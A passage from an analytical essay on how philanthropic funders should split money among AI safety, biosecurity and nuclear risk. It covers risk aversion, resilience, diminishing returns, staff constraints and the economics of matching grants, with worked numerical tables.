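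This reply has considerable merit. Suppose 100 people are about to die, and a funder can either take a 50% chance of saving them all or save 50 of them, chosen at random. The second plan is safer only in that it makes the number of survivors certain. Each person has a 50% chance of living under either plan, so none of them has a personal reason to prefer the safer one.

Buchak leaves open whether donors should adopt their own attitude to risk or that of the people they are trying to help. Since many people dislike risk, either choice will often favor caution. It doesn't in the example of the 100 people, because each person faces the same odds under both plans. People's attitude to risk matters more when the same people would get either a small sure benefit or a large unlikely one. Snowden's reply is therefore strongest when a gamble spreads its risk evenly over everyone, as many grants against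 global catastrophes do.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of risk aversion. A donor may be averse to risk in how good the world turns out to be, or to risk in how much good they personally do. The paper's coin-toss example, which JKM borrowed, shows that the second kind can lead a single donor to choose the worse gift.

Two donors who share this attitude can also make their combined result worse. In another of the paper's examples, each can fund either a safe project that saves two lives but does some small harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. Donors who care about their own record both choose the safe project, and together they save four lives and do the harm twice. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives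 for certain and done no harm. Two foundations that each insist on visible results could make the same mistake.

### Risk aversion and extinction

Risk aversion about the world as a whole avoids this criticism, but it gives little reason to split money between existential risks. Suppose the only outcomes that matter are extinction and survival. A grant with a 50% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by two percentage points then leaves the same overall risk as a grant sure to lower it by one. Buchak's rule ranks plans by the chance of survival they leave, whether or not the donor squares that chance to reflect risk aversion. Cautious and bold funders should therefore divide their money the same way, which may mean spending it all on AI.

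When the outcomes vary more, caution can favour concentrating. Suppose the world is worth 100 without a catastrophe, 90 after a severe pandemic and 0 after extinction, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point and cutting the chance of the pandemic by ten percentage points each add one unit of expected value. With squared weights, the first raises the score by 1.77, the second by 1.50, and splitting the money between them by 1.61. The risk-averse funder should therefore spend everything on preventing extinction, because it is the worst outcome.

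Buchak calls this kind of spending existential insurance, and finds that risk-averse donors prefer it to a sure benefit of equal expected value. Ambiguity aversion, however, would tend to move money away from catastrophic risks altogether, towards programmes such as malaria nets, because nobody knows how much such insurance lowers the risk. *Longtermism risk and extinction* discusses an argument that a sufficiently risk-averse donor should instead help to hasten human extinction, since humanity might otherwise have a long and miserable future.

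### Robustness when the models are poor

A funder can reject risk aversion and still doubt the numbers in its calculations. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of their wealth, makes "robust diversification" one of five principles in its guide for donors, *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*. Its reason is that nobody knows how likely nuclear war is, how bad it would be or which projects would reduce the danger. A "robust" set of grants usually means one that does tolerably well under many assumptions, even if another set might do better under the most likely one.

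The guide's estimates show how much can depend on a guess. It cites Martin Hellman's estimate that the annual chance of nuclear war is around 1%, with bounds of 0.1% and 10%. A funder that gives the three figures equal weight gets an average of 3.7%, nine-tenths of which comes from the highest figure. If it cuts that figure's weight from a third to a tenth and divides the rest equally between the other two, the average falls to about 1.5%. The estimated value of preventing a given share of nuclear wars also falls by 60%, though the funder has learned nothing new. A similar change in weights could just as easily reverse a ranking of causes based on such figures.

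Splitting money across risks limits the damage from choosing the wrong model of the world. Suppose a funder has two models that imply different returns per $1 million.

| Choice | Good done if model 1 is right | Good done if model 2 is right | Largest shortfall from the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to AI safety | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| All to biosecurity | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Half to each | 6 | 3.5 | 4 |

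The even split has the smallest worst-case shortfall of the three options. But if the funder thinks model 1 has at least a 39% chance of being right, giving everything to AI safety does more good on average. The split therefore makes sense only if the funder cannot say even roughly whether the chance is above or below 39%, or cares more about avoiding a bad mistake than about the average. The second reason is close to the risk aversion that Snowden rejects. The first is more defensible, but only if the funder really cannot judge between the two models.

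Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* deliberately spreads its funding across four portfolios: great-power conflict and nuclear risk, AI safety and governance, biosecurity, and an experimental portfolio for work that fits none of the others. They share the thesis that the world can't handle transformative technology safely unless the great powers cooperate.

The thesis is most useful for choosing which work between rival states to fund. Founders Pledge funds backchannel diplomacy, in which current, former or likely future officials of rival powers talk outside formal negotiations. It estimates that philanthropists spend a total of $1 million to $4 million a year on such talks involving the United States, so a $2 million grant would increase the total by 50% to 200%. One series of meetings could also help with AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons, so the funder would not have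 to decide which mattered most.

Founders Pledge also cites its independence to justify its choices. It says it can act where the largest funders are too slow, too politically constrained or too closely tied to particular people. For example, it originated a conclave on extreme risks and relations between the great powers, held at the US National Academy of Sciences, and other funders later supported it. In biosecurity, it works with Coefficient Giving to bring in new donors so that the field depends less on any single donor. These are reasons to fund what others leave out, and they would support a funder that specializes in one risk as well as one that spreads its money across several.

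The programme's four portfolios are less varied than they seem. If Washington and Beijing refuse to cooperate on anything for a decade, both the diplomacy and any AI work that depends on an agreement between them will suffer. The biosecurity portfolio is safer because a new donor to pandemic defences is useful whatever the two governments do, but that also means it depends little on the thesis.

A funder may also spread its money because it never decided whether to concentrate it. Giving something to every programme avoids an argument among staff and keeps every grantee content, and the funder can later justify the split by citing "deep uncertainty". Karnofsky admitted in 2016 that his organisation had no detailed framework for setting shares, and Coefficient Giving still has no exact formula. Lacking one is probably unavoidable where values conflict. It is harder to justify between AI and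 biosecurity, because the funder can at least say what evidence would make it move money from one to the other. If no evidence would, the split probably has little to do with uncertainty.

The commenter who questioned Chappell's buckets also argued that wide uncertainty about where to give is a reason to spend some of the money instead on research that would reduce it, and thinks funders do too little of this. Suppose the two models in the table are equally likely and the funder has $100 million. An even split does 475 units of good on average, and giving everything to AI safety does 550. Finding out which model is right before giving would raise the average to 800, so the funder could spend up to $31 million on the answer and still do more good than by giving everything to AI safety. Real research seldom gives so clear an answer, and a funder who expects transformative AI within a few years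 may not have time to wait for it.

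## The case for funding defences where AI worsens other risks

Some people think "AI or other risks" is a poor way to divide the money, because AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways. Humans might lose control of an AI system, or they might keep control and use it to engineer a pandemic or fight a war. A funder who accepts this will fund both alignment research and defences against the dangers that AI makes more likely or more deadly.

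### Splitting the risk by route

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest on AI worldviews, gives numerical estimates for this position. It assumes that by 2070 someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable cognitive work as well as a human professional. Loss of control means that humans cannot adequately limit, redirect or stop what an AI system does. In the other routes, people misuse AI that they still control. The rows and columns below don't quite add up because of rounding.

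| Route to catastrophe | Permanent (existential) | Recoverable | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 5.7% | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Other routes | 6.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| All routes | 11.7% | 14.3% | 26.0% |

The 26% comes from forecasts on the website Metaculus. Forecasters there saw a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. If that happened, they saw a 46% chance that an AI failure would be the cause. Multiplying the two gives 17%. The contestants divided this by 65%, a rough figure for the chance of AGI by 2070, to get the risk in worlds where AGI arrives.

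They then split the 26% using 16 scenarios, which differ in how fiercely companies and countries compete, how fast AI improves, whether one AGI system dominates, and whether AI tries to do what its operators want. For each scenario they guessed what share of catastrophes would come from loss of control and how often the world would recover. On average, loss of control causes 35% of the catastrophes, and 63% of those are permanent. Of the 65% that happen by other routes, about 35% are permanent. The chance of a permanent catastrophe is therefore about 6% from loss of control and about 6% from the other routes combined.

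The guesses about recovery matter most. The contestants think that losing 95% of the population would be enough to collapse civilisation, because the survivors could not extract the remaining fossil fuels without heavy machinery. They also think someone using AGI to design pathogens would have a large advantage over defenders. Campos, who thinks that about 1,000 survivors could restart the species, would expect far fewer permanent losses. If every loss of control were permanent but only 12% of the other catastrophes were, the split between permanent losses from each would be about 9% to 2%, even with the frequency of both kinds of catastrophe unchanged.

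A funder who also cares about recoverable catastrophes should compare the totals in the last column, where the other routes come to nearly twice as much as loss of control.

The 26% is a weak basis for either comparison. The Metaculus questions treated nuclear war and biological catastrophe as separate causes from AI failure, so a forecaster may well have counted an AI-assisted pandemic under biology. The questions were also about mass death, while the contestants' other routes include lasting totalitarianism, worse public reasoning and the gradual erosion of human values, which can all happen without deaths. The border between loss of control and the other routes is blurred too. A war counts as loss of control if automated military systems escalate it by accident, but not if people escalate it on purpose with AI's help.

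### What the split implies for a budget

The contestants advised Open Philanthropy to broaden its priorities beyond misaligned AI that seeks power. They suggested looking for safeguards against AI-assisted pandemics, such as limits on using AI in research that could also help people make weapons, and stronger international rules on biological weapons. To reduce the risk of nuclear war, they suggested persuading governments to give leaders more time to decide whether to launch. They thought Open Philanthropy was best placed to fund this work because it already made grants in both AI and biosecurity.

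The advice would be weaker if the split were 10% to 2%. The contestants agree that a hypothetical split of 8% to 2% would justify concentrating on loss of control. The table below applies the earlier rough rule of dividing each risk by the money already going to it. It assumes that $1.8 billion a year goes to preventing loss of control and $300 million to defences against the other routes.

| Loss of control | Other routes that defences can reduce | How a funder divides a new $1 billion |
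|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | Everything to defences |
| 6% | 3% | $267 million to loss of control, $733 million to defences |
| 8% | 2% | $680 million to loss of control, $320 million to defences |
| 10% | 2% | $783 million to loss of control, $217 million to defences |

The contestants' 6% includes totalitarianism and value erosion, which vaccines and air filters cannot prevent, and the second row allows for this. At 10% to 2%, the existing budgets are close to the right proportions, so the funder mostly increases them together. The first $60 million still goes to defences, and a funder who thinks alignment research is making little progress would give defences more.

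### The argument for resilience

The case for defences is also stronger if highly capable AI models remain widely available, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They favour a broad portfolio of defences, with alignment as only one part, and call resilience the most neglected part today. They published the essay to launch their research nonprofit, STABL, which plans to work on resilience among other things.

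The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, by Kapoor and Narayanan, defines resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. It contrasts this with nonproliferation, keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions delay wide access by a few months at most. After that, society needs defences that work no matter who has the model.

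In biology, those defences can target the steps a would-be attacker must take after consulting an AI system. The attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill. Companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments can track access to dangerous materials. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that such measures "help regardless of whether biorisks are from AI".

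Their main precedent is cybersecurity. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used the same tools, with deeper access to their own systems than attackers had, and software became safer. The transition was still rough, and for a while 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines. The precedent is less comforting for pandemics, because a shop can restore its website after an attack, but a country that learns to contain engineered viruses only after the first one has spread will already have lost many people.

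The case for resilience is older than these essays and doesn't depend on their view of AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many existing approaches tried to change how developers build and release dangerous capabilities, and proposed a three-step cycle for society to adapt to those capabilities as well. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects that comparison but allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, since defenders cannot safely slow down while their adversaries speed up.

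Resilience would help less against a misaligned superintelligence. Better masks and more secure power grids would block some ways for such a system to do harm, but it could look for others. Resilience is most useful against human attackers and AI systems that are dangerous but not overwhelmingly powerful.

The contest entry and the case for resilience are also in tension. The contestants estimate a high risk partly because they think attackers have the advantage, while Kapoor and Narayanan think defences can work because attackers face so many practical obstacles. Spending on defence may achieve little against a large danger if the contestants are right, but would provide more protection against a smaller danger if Kapoor and Narayanan are. A funder who accepts both the contestants' risk estimate and Kapoor and Narayanan's view of defences will probably overestimate what its grants can do.

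Whether resilience is the most neglected defence depends on whose spending is counted. Governments and companies already pay for a lot of cybersecurity and public health. But Kapoor and Narayanan think the American government invests too little in resilience, because building it requires legislators, agencies and many local bodies to act together, whereas the executive branch can restrict a few AI companies on its own. The need for coordination can also limit what a foundation achieves. A $5 million grant to design a better system for screening DNA orders does little good unless someone persuades the sellers to use it.

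### The OpenAI Foundation's programme

The OpenAI Foundation has organised a large programme around this idea. Zaremba, who runs it, writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment. The foundation now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". Zaremba's model is how societies made fire and electricity safer, through building codes, hydrants, circuit breakers and independent testing laboratories. Fire safety took millennia to develop and electrical safety took decades, but there may be only years to do the same for AI.

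The biosecurity part of the programme prioritises defences that work against any pathogen, because AI could help people create many different ones. These defences include protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures such as vaccines. The cybersecurity part will focus on important organisations that can't afford to defend themselves as large companies do. The part on AI models will support independent evaluators and alignment research, so the programme will fund alignment work as well as defences.

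The eventual size of the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme is unclear. The foundation expects to invest $25 billion in AI resilience and life sciences "in the years ahead", but it has not published an end date or a split between the two, which its website lists as separate programmes. Life sciences includes work on diseases such as Alzheimer's that has little to do with catastrophic risk. Some of the resilience programme also has little to do with it, such as work on AI's effects on young people.

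The foundation's stake in OpenAI also gives it a financial interest in how people respond to AI risk. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. An air filter is just as useful if the foundation pays for it, but other funders may have to pay for work that would restrict what OpenAI can build or sell.

Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* also advises other donors to support resilience, alongside government capacity, coordination among the major players and technical safety research.

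### Work with no AI label

A funder who considers only risks that AI makes worse can miss larger risks that AI leaves unchanged. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills one person in ten from 0.2% to 0.3%, while the yearly chance of an equally deadly famine after a volcanic eruption stays at 0.4%. A grant that cuts expected deaths from the famine by 1% would prevent a third more expected deaths than a grant that does the same for the pandemic.

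The same funder could also undervalue the pandemic grant by counting only the 0.1 percentage points of risk that AI added. That would leave out two-thirds of the benefit, because the defence also reduces the risk that existed before AI added to it.

Some work can fall outside such a programme. For example, none of the OpenAI Foundation's four areas has an obvious place for ALLFED's plans to feed people after a nuclear winter, or for diplomacy between nuclear powers. The contestants include nuclear war, but one of their main proposals is to move away from launch-on-warning, the policy of firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. That would make war by mistake less likely even if no government ever used AI in its nuclear command systems. A funder should therefore be able to fund the proposal even if the application doesn't mention AI.

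Labels also affect what people apply for. If most of the new money is for AI resilience, a group that studies volcanic winters has a reason to add an AI project it would not otherwise choose, or to describe its existing work as related to AI.

### One grant under different labels

Many grants already fit more than one heading. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a grant to Stephen Turner and colleagues, who will examine how well AI systems' benchmark scores track what they can do in a real biology laboratory. Funders could classify this as either AI evaluation or biosecurity. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reports a grant from OpenAI to the Nuclear Threat Initiative for an international system to share warnings of biological threats from AI. Someone sorting grants by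 the recipient's name would file it under nuclear risk. The British laboratory that Stan reported on has both "AI" and "biosecurity" in its description, so its £100 million could be counted under either heading or, by mistake, under both.

This kind of confusion affected the response to the contest entry. A commenter objected that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme already did quite a bit of work on AI. One of the contestants replied that they had searched its grants database and found nothing. The commenter explained that the grants went to people and groups working on biological risk in general, some of whom also worked on AI. Open Philanthropy could therefore have been funding the work the contestants recommended through grants that a search for AI would miss.

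A foundation with a budget of $100 million a year could spend $70 million on AI safety, $20 million on DNA screening and disease surveillance, and $10 million on reusable respirators that protect hospital and power workers in any airborne pandemic.

| What the foundation calls the respirators | AI share | Biosecurity share | Respirators bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70% | 30% | $10 million worth |
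| AI resilience | 80% | 20% | $10 million worth |

The foundation looks more concentrated on AI in the second row, but the same workers get the same respirators. The respirators filter out a virus that spread from a farm just as well as a similar one that somebody designed with AI. Similarly, Coefficient Giving could have raised AI's share of its combined AI and biosecurity spending in 2025 from about 85% to 100% by calling all its biosecurity grants AI resilience.

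How a grant is labelled affects what else gets funded when a foundation sets each cause's share of the budget before choosing grants. If the board has promised 70% to AI, classing a $10 million respirator grant as AI resilience leaves $10 million less for other AI work and $10 million more for other biosecurity work. A foundation can avoid this by sorting grants by what they buy, such as alignment research, DNA screening or protective equipment, and recording separately whether AI makes the danger worse.

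## How quickly returns fall as a field gets more money

How much a foundation should give each field depends on how large the risks are and on how quickly the value of an additional dollar falls as a field's budget grows. One field can deserve almost all of the foundation's money if that value falls slowly, but even a much smaller risk deserves a good share if it falls fast.

### The equal-margins rule

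Take a risk-neutral funder, meaning one that cares only about expected value, with a budget B to divide among three fields. A field that receives x dollars does w·f(x) units of good, where the weight w stands for the field's importance and the curve f shows how the good grows with money. The funder wants to make the total as large as possible:

w₁f(x₁) + w₂f(x₂) + w₃f(x₃), where x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = B

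Moving one dollar from field 1 to field 2 loses w₁f′(x₁) units of good and gains w₂f′(x₂), where f′ is the slope of the curve. If the gain is bigger than the loss, the funder should move the dollar, then another, until the two are equal. At the best split, the last dollar therefore does equal good in every field that the funder supports:

w₁f′(x₁) = w₂f′(x₂) = w₃f′(x₃)

A field gets nothing if its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar given to each funded field. This rule assumes that each dollar in a field does less good than the one before. That assumption fails if a field achieves nothing until it can afford a laboratory, and the funder then has to compare whole spending plans instead of single dollars.

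Suppose the fields have weights (w) of 10, 3 and 1, and each field's returns depend on the money it receives (x). If returns are logarithmic, f(x) = ln x, the next dollar does w/x units of good, so each field's money should be proportional to its weight. If returns follow a power of the money, f(x) = xᵖ with p between 0 and 1, each field's money should be proportional to w^(1/(1 − p)). That means squaring the weights for square-root returns and raising them to the fifth power when p is 0.8.

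| How good grows with money | Best shares for weights 10, 3 and 1 | Value of the next dollar after a field's budget rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmically | 71%, 21%, 7% | 10% of what it was |
| Ten times the money does twice the good | 82%, 15%, 3% | 20% |
| As the square root | 91%, 8%, 1% | 32% |
| As money to the power 0.8 | 99.8%, 0.2%, almost nothing | 63% |

The row where ten times the money does twice the good is Karnofsky's 2016 guess for fields such as AI risk.

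Switching from logarithmic to square-root returns has the same effect on the split as keeping logarithmic returns and changing the weights to 100, 9 and 1. With a power of 0.8, the equivalent weights are 100,000, 243 and 1. Two funders who agree on the size of every risk can therefore disagree about whether biosecurity should get a fifth of the money or almost none. Anyone who ranks fields by dividing each risk by the money it already receives is assuming logarithmic returns, which spread the money more evenly than the other curves in the table.

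Choosing the wrong curve changes the shares more than it reduces the good the funder does. If the true power is 0.8 and the funder splits its money 71–21–7, it does about 14% less good than it could. If returns follow the square root and the funder puts 99.8% into the top field, it does about 3% less.

Returns may also fall faster than any of these curves show. Akbari and MacKenzie (2025), in *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events*, built a model that divides one budget among 52 projects to protect the state of Iowa from 16 hazards, including floods, cyberattacks and human disease. Each project cuts the chance of a hazard, or the damage it does, by a percentage of what remains, so if two projects each halve the chance of a dam failure, the first removes half of the original risk and the second only a quarter. If every $100 million halved what was left of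 any catastrophic risk, a funder with $1 billion and no other funders to consider would give about $502 million, $328 million and $170 million to fields with weights of 10, 3 and 1. Akbari and MacKenzie assume this pattern and do not test it.

### Subtracting what others already give

These shares apply to all the money in each field, whoever gives it. A single funder has to work out the best total for each field and then subtract what everyone else will give. Its own best split can therefore be very different from the best split of all the money combined.

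Suppose AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear risk have weights of 10, 3 and 1 and existing budgets of $1.8 billion, $300 million and $30 million. The budgets are close to rough totals for philanthropic funding in each field, but the weights are invented. A foundation has $50 million to add.

| Returns | Value of the next dollar (AI safety = 1) | Best use of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Biosecurity 1.8, nuclear risk 6 | All to nuclear risk |
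| Square root | Biosecurity 0.73, nuclear risk 0.77 | All to AI safety |
| Power of 0.8 | Biosecurity 0.43, nuclear risk 0.23 | All to AI safety |

With logarithmic returns, the foundation gives its whole budget to the field with the lowest weight, and would do so with any budget up to $70 million. With square-root returns, it would give its first $1.2 billion to AI safety. A foundation that funds only nuclear security may therefore believe that AI safety should have 71% of all the money but already has more.

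### What studies of research grants have found

Nobody has measured how quickly returns fall as more money goes into work on a catastrophic risk. The nearest large body of evidence concerns whether science funders get more from a few big grants or many small ones. For *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019) screened 3,567 articles and reviewed 92 papers in detail. Nineteen of the studies they found compared grant size with research performance. Seventeen found that bigger grants brought falling returns beyond some point, no detectable benefit, or worse results. The other two linked bigger grants to better results but didn't check whether the gains tailed off.

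| Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,938 grants from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences | Papers and average journal impact factor per laboratory | Modest gains above about $250,000–300,000, and a decline above about $750,000 |
| 1,755 grants from the US National Institute of Mental Health | Citations, adjusted for field | More citations for bigger grants, but falling returns, for basic research above about $4.5 million |
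| 623 US heart, lung and blood grants, in two groups with medians of $1.87 million and $1.03 million | Citations per $1 million, adjusted for field | About the same in both groups |
| 71,936 researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health | Citations | Falling returns |
| 227 projects funded by the American Institute of Biological Sciences | Citations, relative to the field | No significant difference across nine levels of funding |
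| 76 South African research chairs and similar researchers without chairs | Cost of each extra paper | 22 times as high for the chairs |

The 17 studies don't all support small grants. In the heart, lung and blood study, large and small grants produced about the same number of citations per million dollars. The point where returns start to fall also varies, from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million.

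Even studies that favour small grants can imply that returns fall fairly slowly as funding grows. In *Scientific funding agencies gain more by allocating small grants*, Kersten and Bishara summarise a study of Canadian researchers in which two small grants produced 20% more high-impact articles than one large grant. If the two small grants together cost as much as the large one, output grows roughly as money to the power 0.74. If the same relationship held for whole fields with weights of 10, 3 and 1, the best split would give the top field 99% of the money, which would support putting nearly everything into AI.

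The finding that returns fall as grants get larger probably doesn't hold for fields, because the studies measure what happens when one researcher or group gets more money. A field can also grow by adding researchers. As long as there are more good people to fund, a funder can keep each grant small and avoid most of the fall in returns. This evidence is therefore more useful for deciding how to divide money within AI safety than for deciding how much AI safety should get. Aagaard and colleagues deliberately left out studies of how funders divide money between disciplines.

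It is also hard to separate the effect of grant size in these studies from the effect of who gets the large grants. Of the 24 empirical studies in the review, including five that didn't compare grant sizes directly, 22 used observational data and ten reported only simple correlations. Agencies choose who gets large grants, and they may choose people whose work is expensive. A team running a long clinical study, for example, will publish fewer papers per dollar even if it spends the money well. Almost half of the 92 papers cover medicine, and more than half concern the United States or Canada.

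Publication counts are a poor measure of returns in safety work. AI safety funders want to make dangerous systems less dangerous, and one method that the leading companies adopt may do more to achieve this than a hundred well-cited papers. Some of the most useful work isn't a paper. Coefficient Giving counts Cybench among its successes, a test of AI systems' hacking ability that developers and government institutes run before a model's release. Citation counts might reflect some of Cybench's value, but they would miss a private briefing that persuaded a company to delay a release.

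Some safety research also needs a lot of computing power. Advocates of large grants say that concentrated money pays for equipment and specialists that small teams can't afford. One study in the review offers some support for this, finding that Japanese centres of excellence produced more research in four of eight scientific fields. A funder could therefore reasonably back many small teams where the work needs mostly people, and a few large ones where it needs mostly computers.

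### When staff are scarcer than money

The equal-margins rule treats money as the only thing in short supply. In September 2026, Coefficient still named staff time as its main constraint, and a funder short of staff needs a second price in its calculation. A grant is worth making only if

good done > λ × dollars + μ × staff hours

where λ is the good the funder's last dollar would do elsewhere and μ is the good done by the last hour of staff time. Compare a $20 million AI grant that does one unit of good per $1 million with a $1 million nuclear grant that does five. The nuclear grant is much better per dollar. But if each takes 100 hours to investigate, those hours produce 20 units of good in AI and only five in nuclear risk. A funder with plenty of money and few staff should make the AI grant first. A field that can absorb very large grants therefore has an advantage that has nothing to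 do with the quality of its next dollar.

Coefficient Giving has tried to make more grants per hour of work. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Most of Coefficient's catastrophic risk grants above $20 million date from 2026.

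Some good AI safety projects may go unfunded because grantmakers lack the time to read their proposals. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. As a grantmaker at Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or wait too long. Coefficient later paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly so that staff could look for projects themselves. A single call can bring in 500 proposals, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. But none of these accounts says how many good proposals failed for lack of staff, and 80,000 Hours warns that some proposals other funders passed over deserved to be rejected.

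There is evidence against the staff explanation too. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its giving. But when the team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. The two shortages can look alike from outside because both leave money unspent.

Commenters on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* debated that claim. One extrapolated from an older count to estimate that there are about 1,400 full-time AI safety workers, or 28 for each of roughly 50 grantmakers, and said this load didn't seem impossible. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the count probably missed people in companies and universities, and that the number of people who could work on safety if funded mattered more. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, argued that when money is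 plentiful and strong applicants are few, extra grantmakers help only if they can create good projects. He wanted much better evidence that they can.

The best-known example cited for the view that AI safety can absorb more money is MATS, a training programme for researchers in the field. Coefficient gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes about 100 people at a time and admits 4–7% of applicants, which implies roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applications per cohort. Many people evidently want to enter the field, but the low admission rate doesn't show how many rejected applicants would do useful research. More than 1,500 people applied for grantmaking and generalist roles at Coefficient itself in 2026, yet it said it often ended hiring rounds with too few people above its bar. It gave the demands on managers' time as one reason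 for not lowering that bar.

Returns can also fall because salaries rise. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more salary money so that they can compete for talent, but it hasn't published figures on what they pay. A hypothetical group employs 100 researchers at $200,000 each, for $20 million a year. To attract 20 more from AI companies, it has to raise everyone's pay to $250,000, which brings the total to $30 million. Each new researcher therefore costs the funder $500,000 a year, twice their own salary. The raises might also be useful for keeping some of the original 100 from leaving, but a funder that counted only new researchers would see its returns fall sharply.

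### Whether the last grant has got worse

AI safety spending has grown so much that the quality of the marginal grant should show how quickly returns fall. 80,000 Hours estimates that the field received about $9 million in donations in 2017, and Coefficient alone expects to commit more than a hundred times that in 2026. If returns were logarithmic and nothing else had changed, an extra dollar would now do less than 1% of the good it did in 2017.

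No funder has published a measure of how the value of its last grant changed as its grantmaking grew tenfold. The closest evidence is Jake Mendel's account of a tripling in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*. He writes that his team tripled its staff in a year and roughly tripled its grants, while the spread of impact per dollar stayed about the same. If the returns curve were fixed, tripling spending would cut the value of the next dollar to 33% of its earlier value with logarithmic returns, 58% with square-root returns and 80% with returns that follow a power of 0.8. Taken at face value, Mendel's account fits only the 0.8 power curve.

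But the returns curve shifted as the field grew. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that AI progress has given safety researchers better tools, brought in many more qualified people and made politicians more interested. If the number of good projects triples while the budget triples, the last grant can be as good as before even if returns are logarithmic. Coefficient also admits that it was slow to act on its view that AI progress was raising the returns to technical research, which left it with a backlog of good grants to make. While a funder works through such a backlog, the quality of its grants will stay steady.

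Staff also contributed to the tripling by helping to design the projects they fund. Mendel describes a researcher, Jason Gross, who asked for $10,000 of computing power. After several conversations about more ambitious plans, Gross and a colleague received $1 million to try to start something in software verification (mathematically proving that programs do what they should). If the new project was better, the grantmaker created an opportunity that was not among the proposals it had received. But a funder with too much money would also encourage larger requests, and we can only tell which happened here from the project's results.

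Other evidence suggests that returns fall slowly. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* lists fictionalised versions of grants that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected, so that donors could see what more money would buy. The fund expected extra donations to pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. The list is some years old and comes from a small fund whose near misses included six-month stipends for independent researchers, so it is weak evidence about a $70 million grant. More funders could publish such lists, which would help settle part of this argument at little expense.

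In global health, where charities are easier to compare, Coefficient does report a fall. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* quotes Coefficient as conceding that the marginal cost-effectiveness of money GiveWell directs will be lower than in the past couple of years. AI safety might be different, since the field is younger and is gaining researchers quickly, but funders there are also less likely to notice a fall. 80,000 Hours says that AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. In June 2026, Hazell said that funders in the field were investigating grants less rigorously than a year before.

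It is also too early to judge the large recent commitments, because much of the money funders committed in 2026 will buy work in 2027 and later. Coefficient's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, covers two years, and its $68 million grant to Epoch AI, an AI forecasting and data group, covers three. The evidence so far gives good reason to doubt that returns in AI safety fell as fast as a logarithmic curve predicts while funding tripled. But it can't show that returns would hold up through a further tenfold rise, particularly if funding grew faster than researchers and managers could join the field.

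### The claim that outside donors can do 2 to 5 times as well

In October 2025, Coefficient said it could typically recommend to outside donors AI safety grants that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money. By this estimate, a dollar for AI safety can do more good coming from an outside donor than from Good Ventures, but the estimate doesn't compare AI safety with other fields.

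One reason is that Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient's staff think are outstanding, including some to conservative groups working on AI policy. Another is that a right-of-centre policy group is more persuasive with right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Coefficient also expects independent donors to catch its mistakes, and thinks the whole field is short of money. It estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024.

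Many grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so a dollar from someone else can unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures. This can produce a large multiple from a fairly ordinary grant. Let the marginal Good Ventures dollar do one unit of good and a dollar to the grantee do v. The outside dollar does v directly. It also moves a Good Ventures dollar from a use worth 1 to a use worth v, for a total of

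v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

A grantee 1.5 times as good as the last project Good Ventures paid for therefore gives a multiple of 2, and one 3 times as good gives a multiple of 5. Matching could account for a good part of Coefficient's claim even if no outside donor found a project five times as good.

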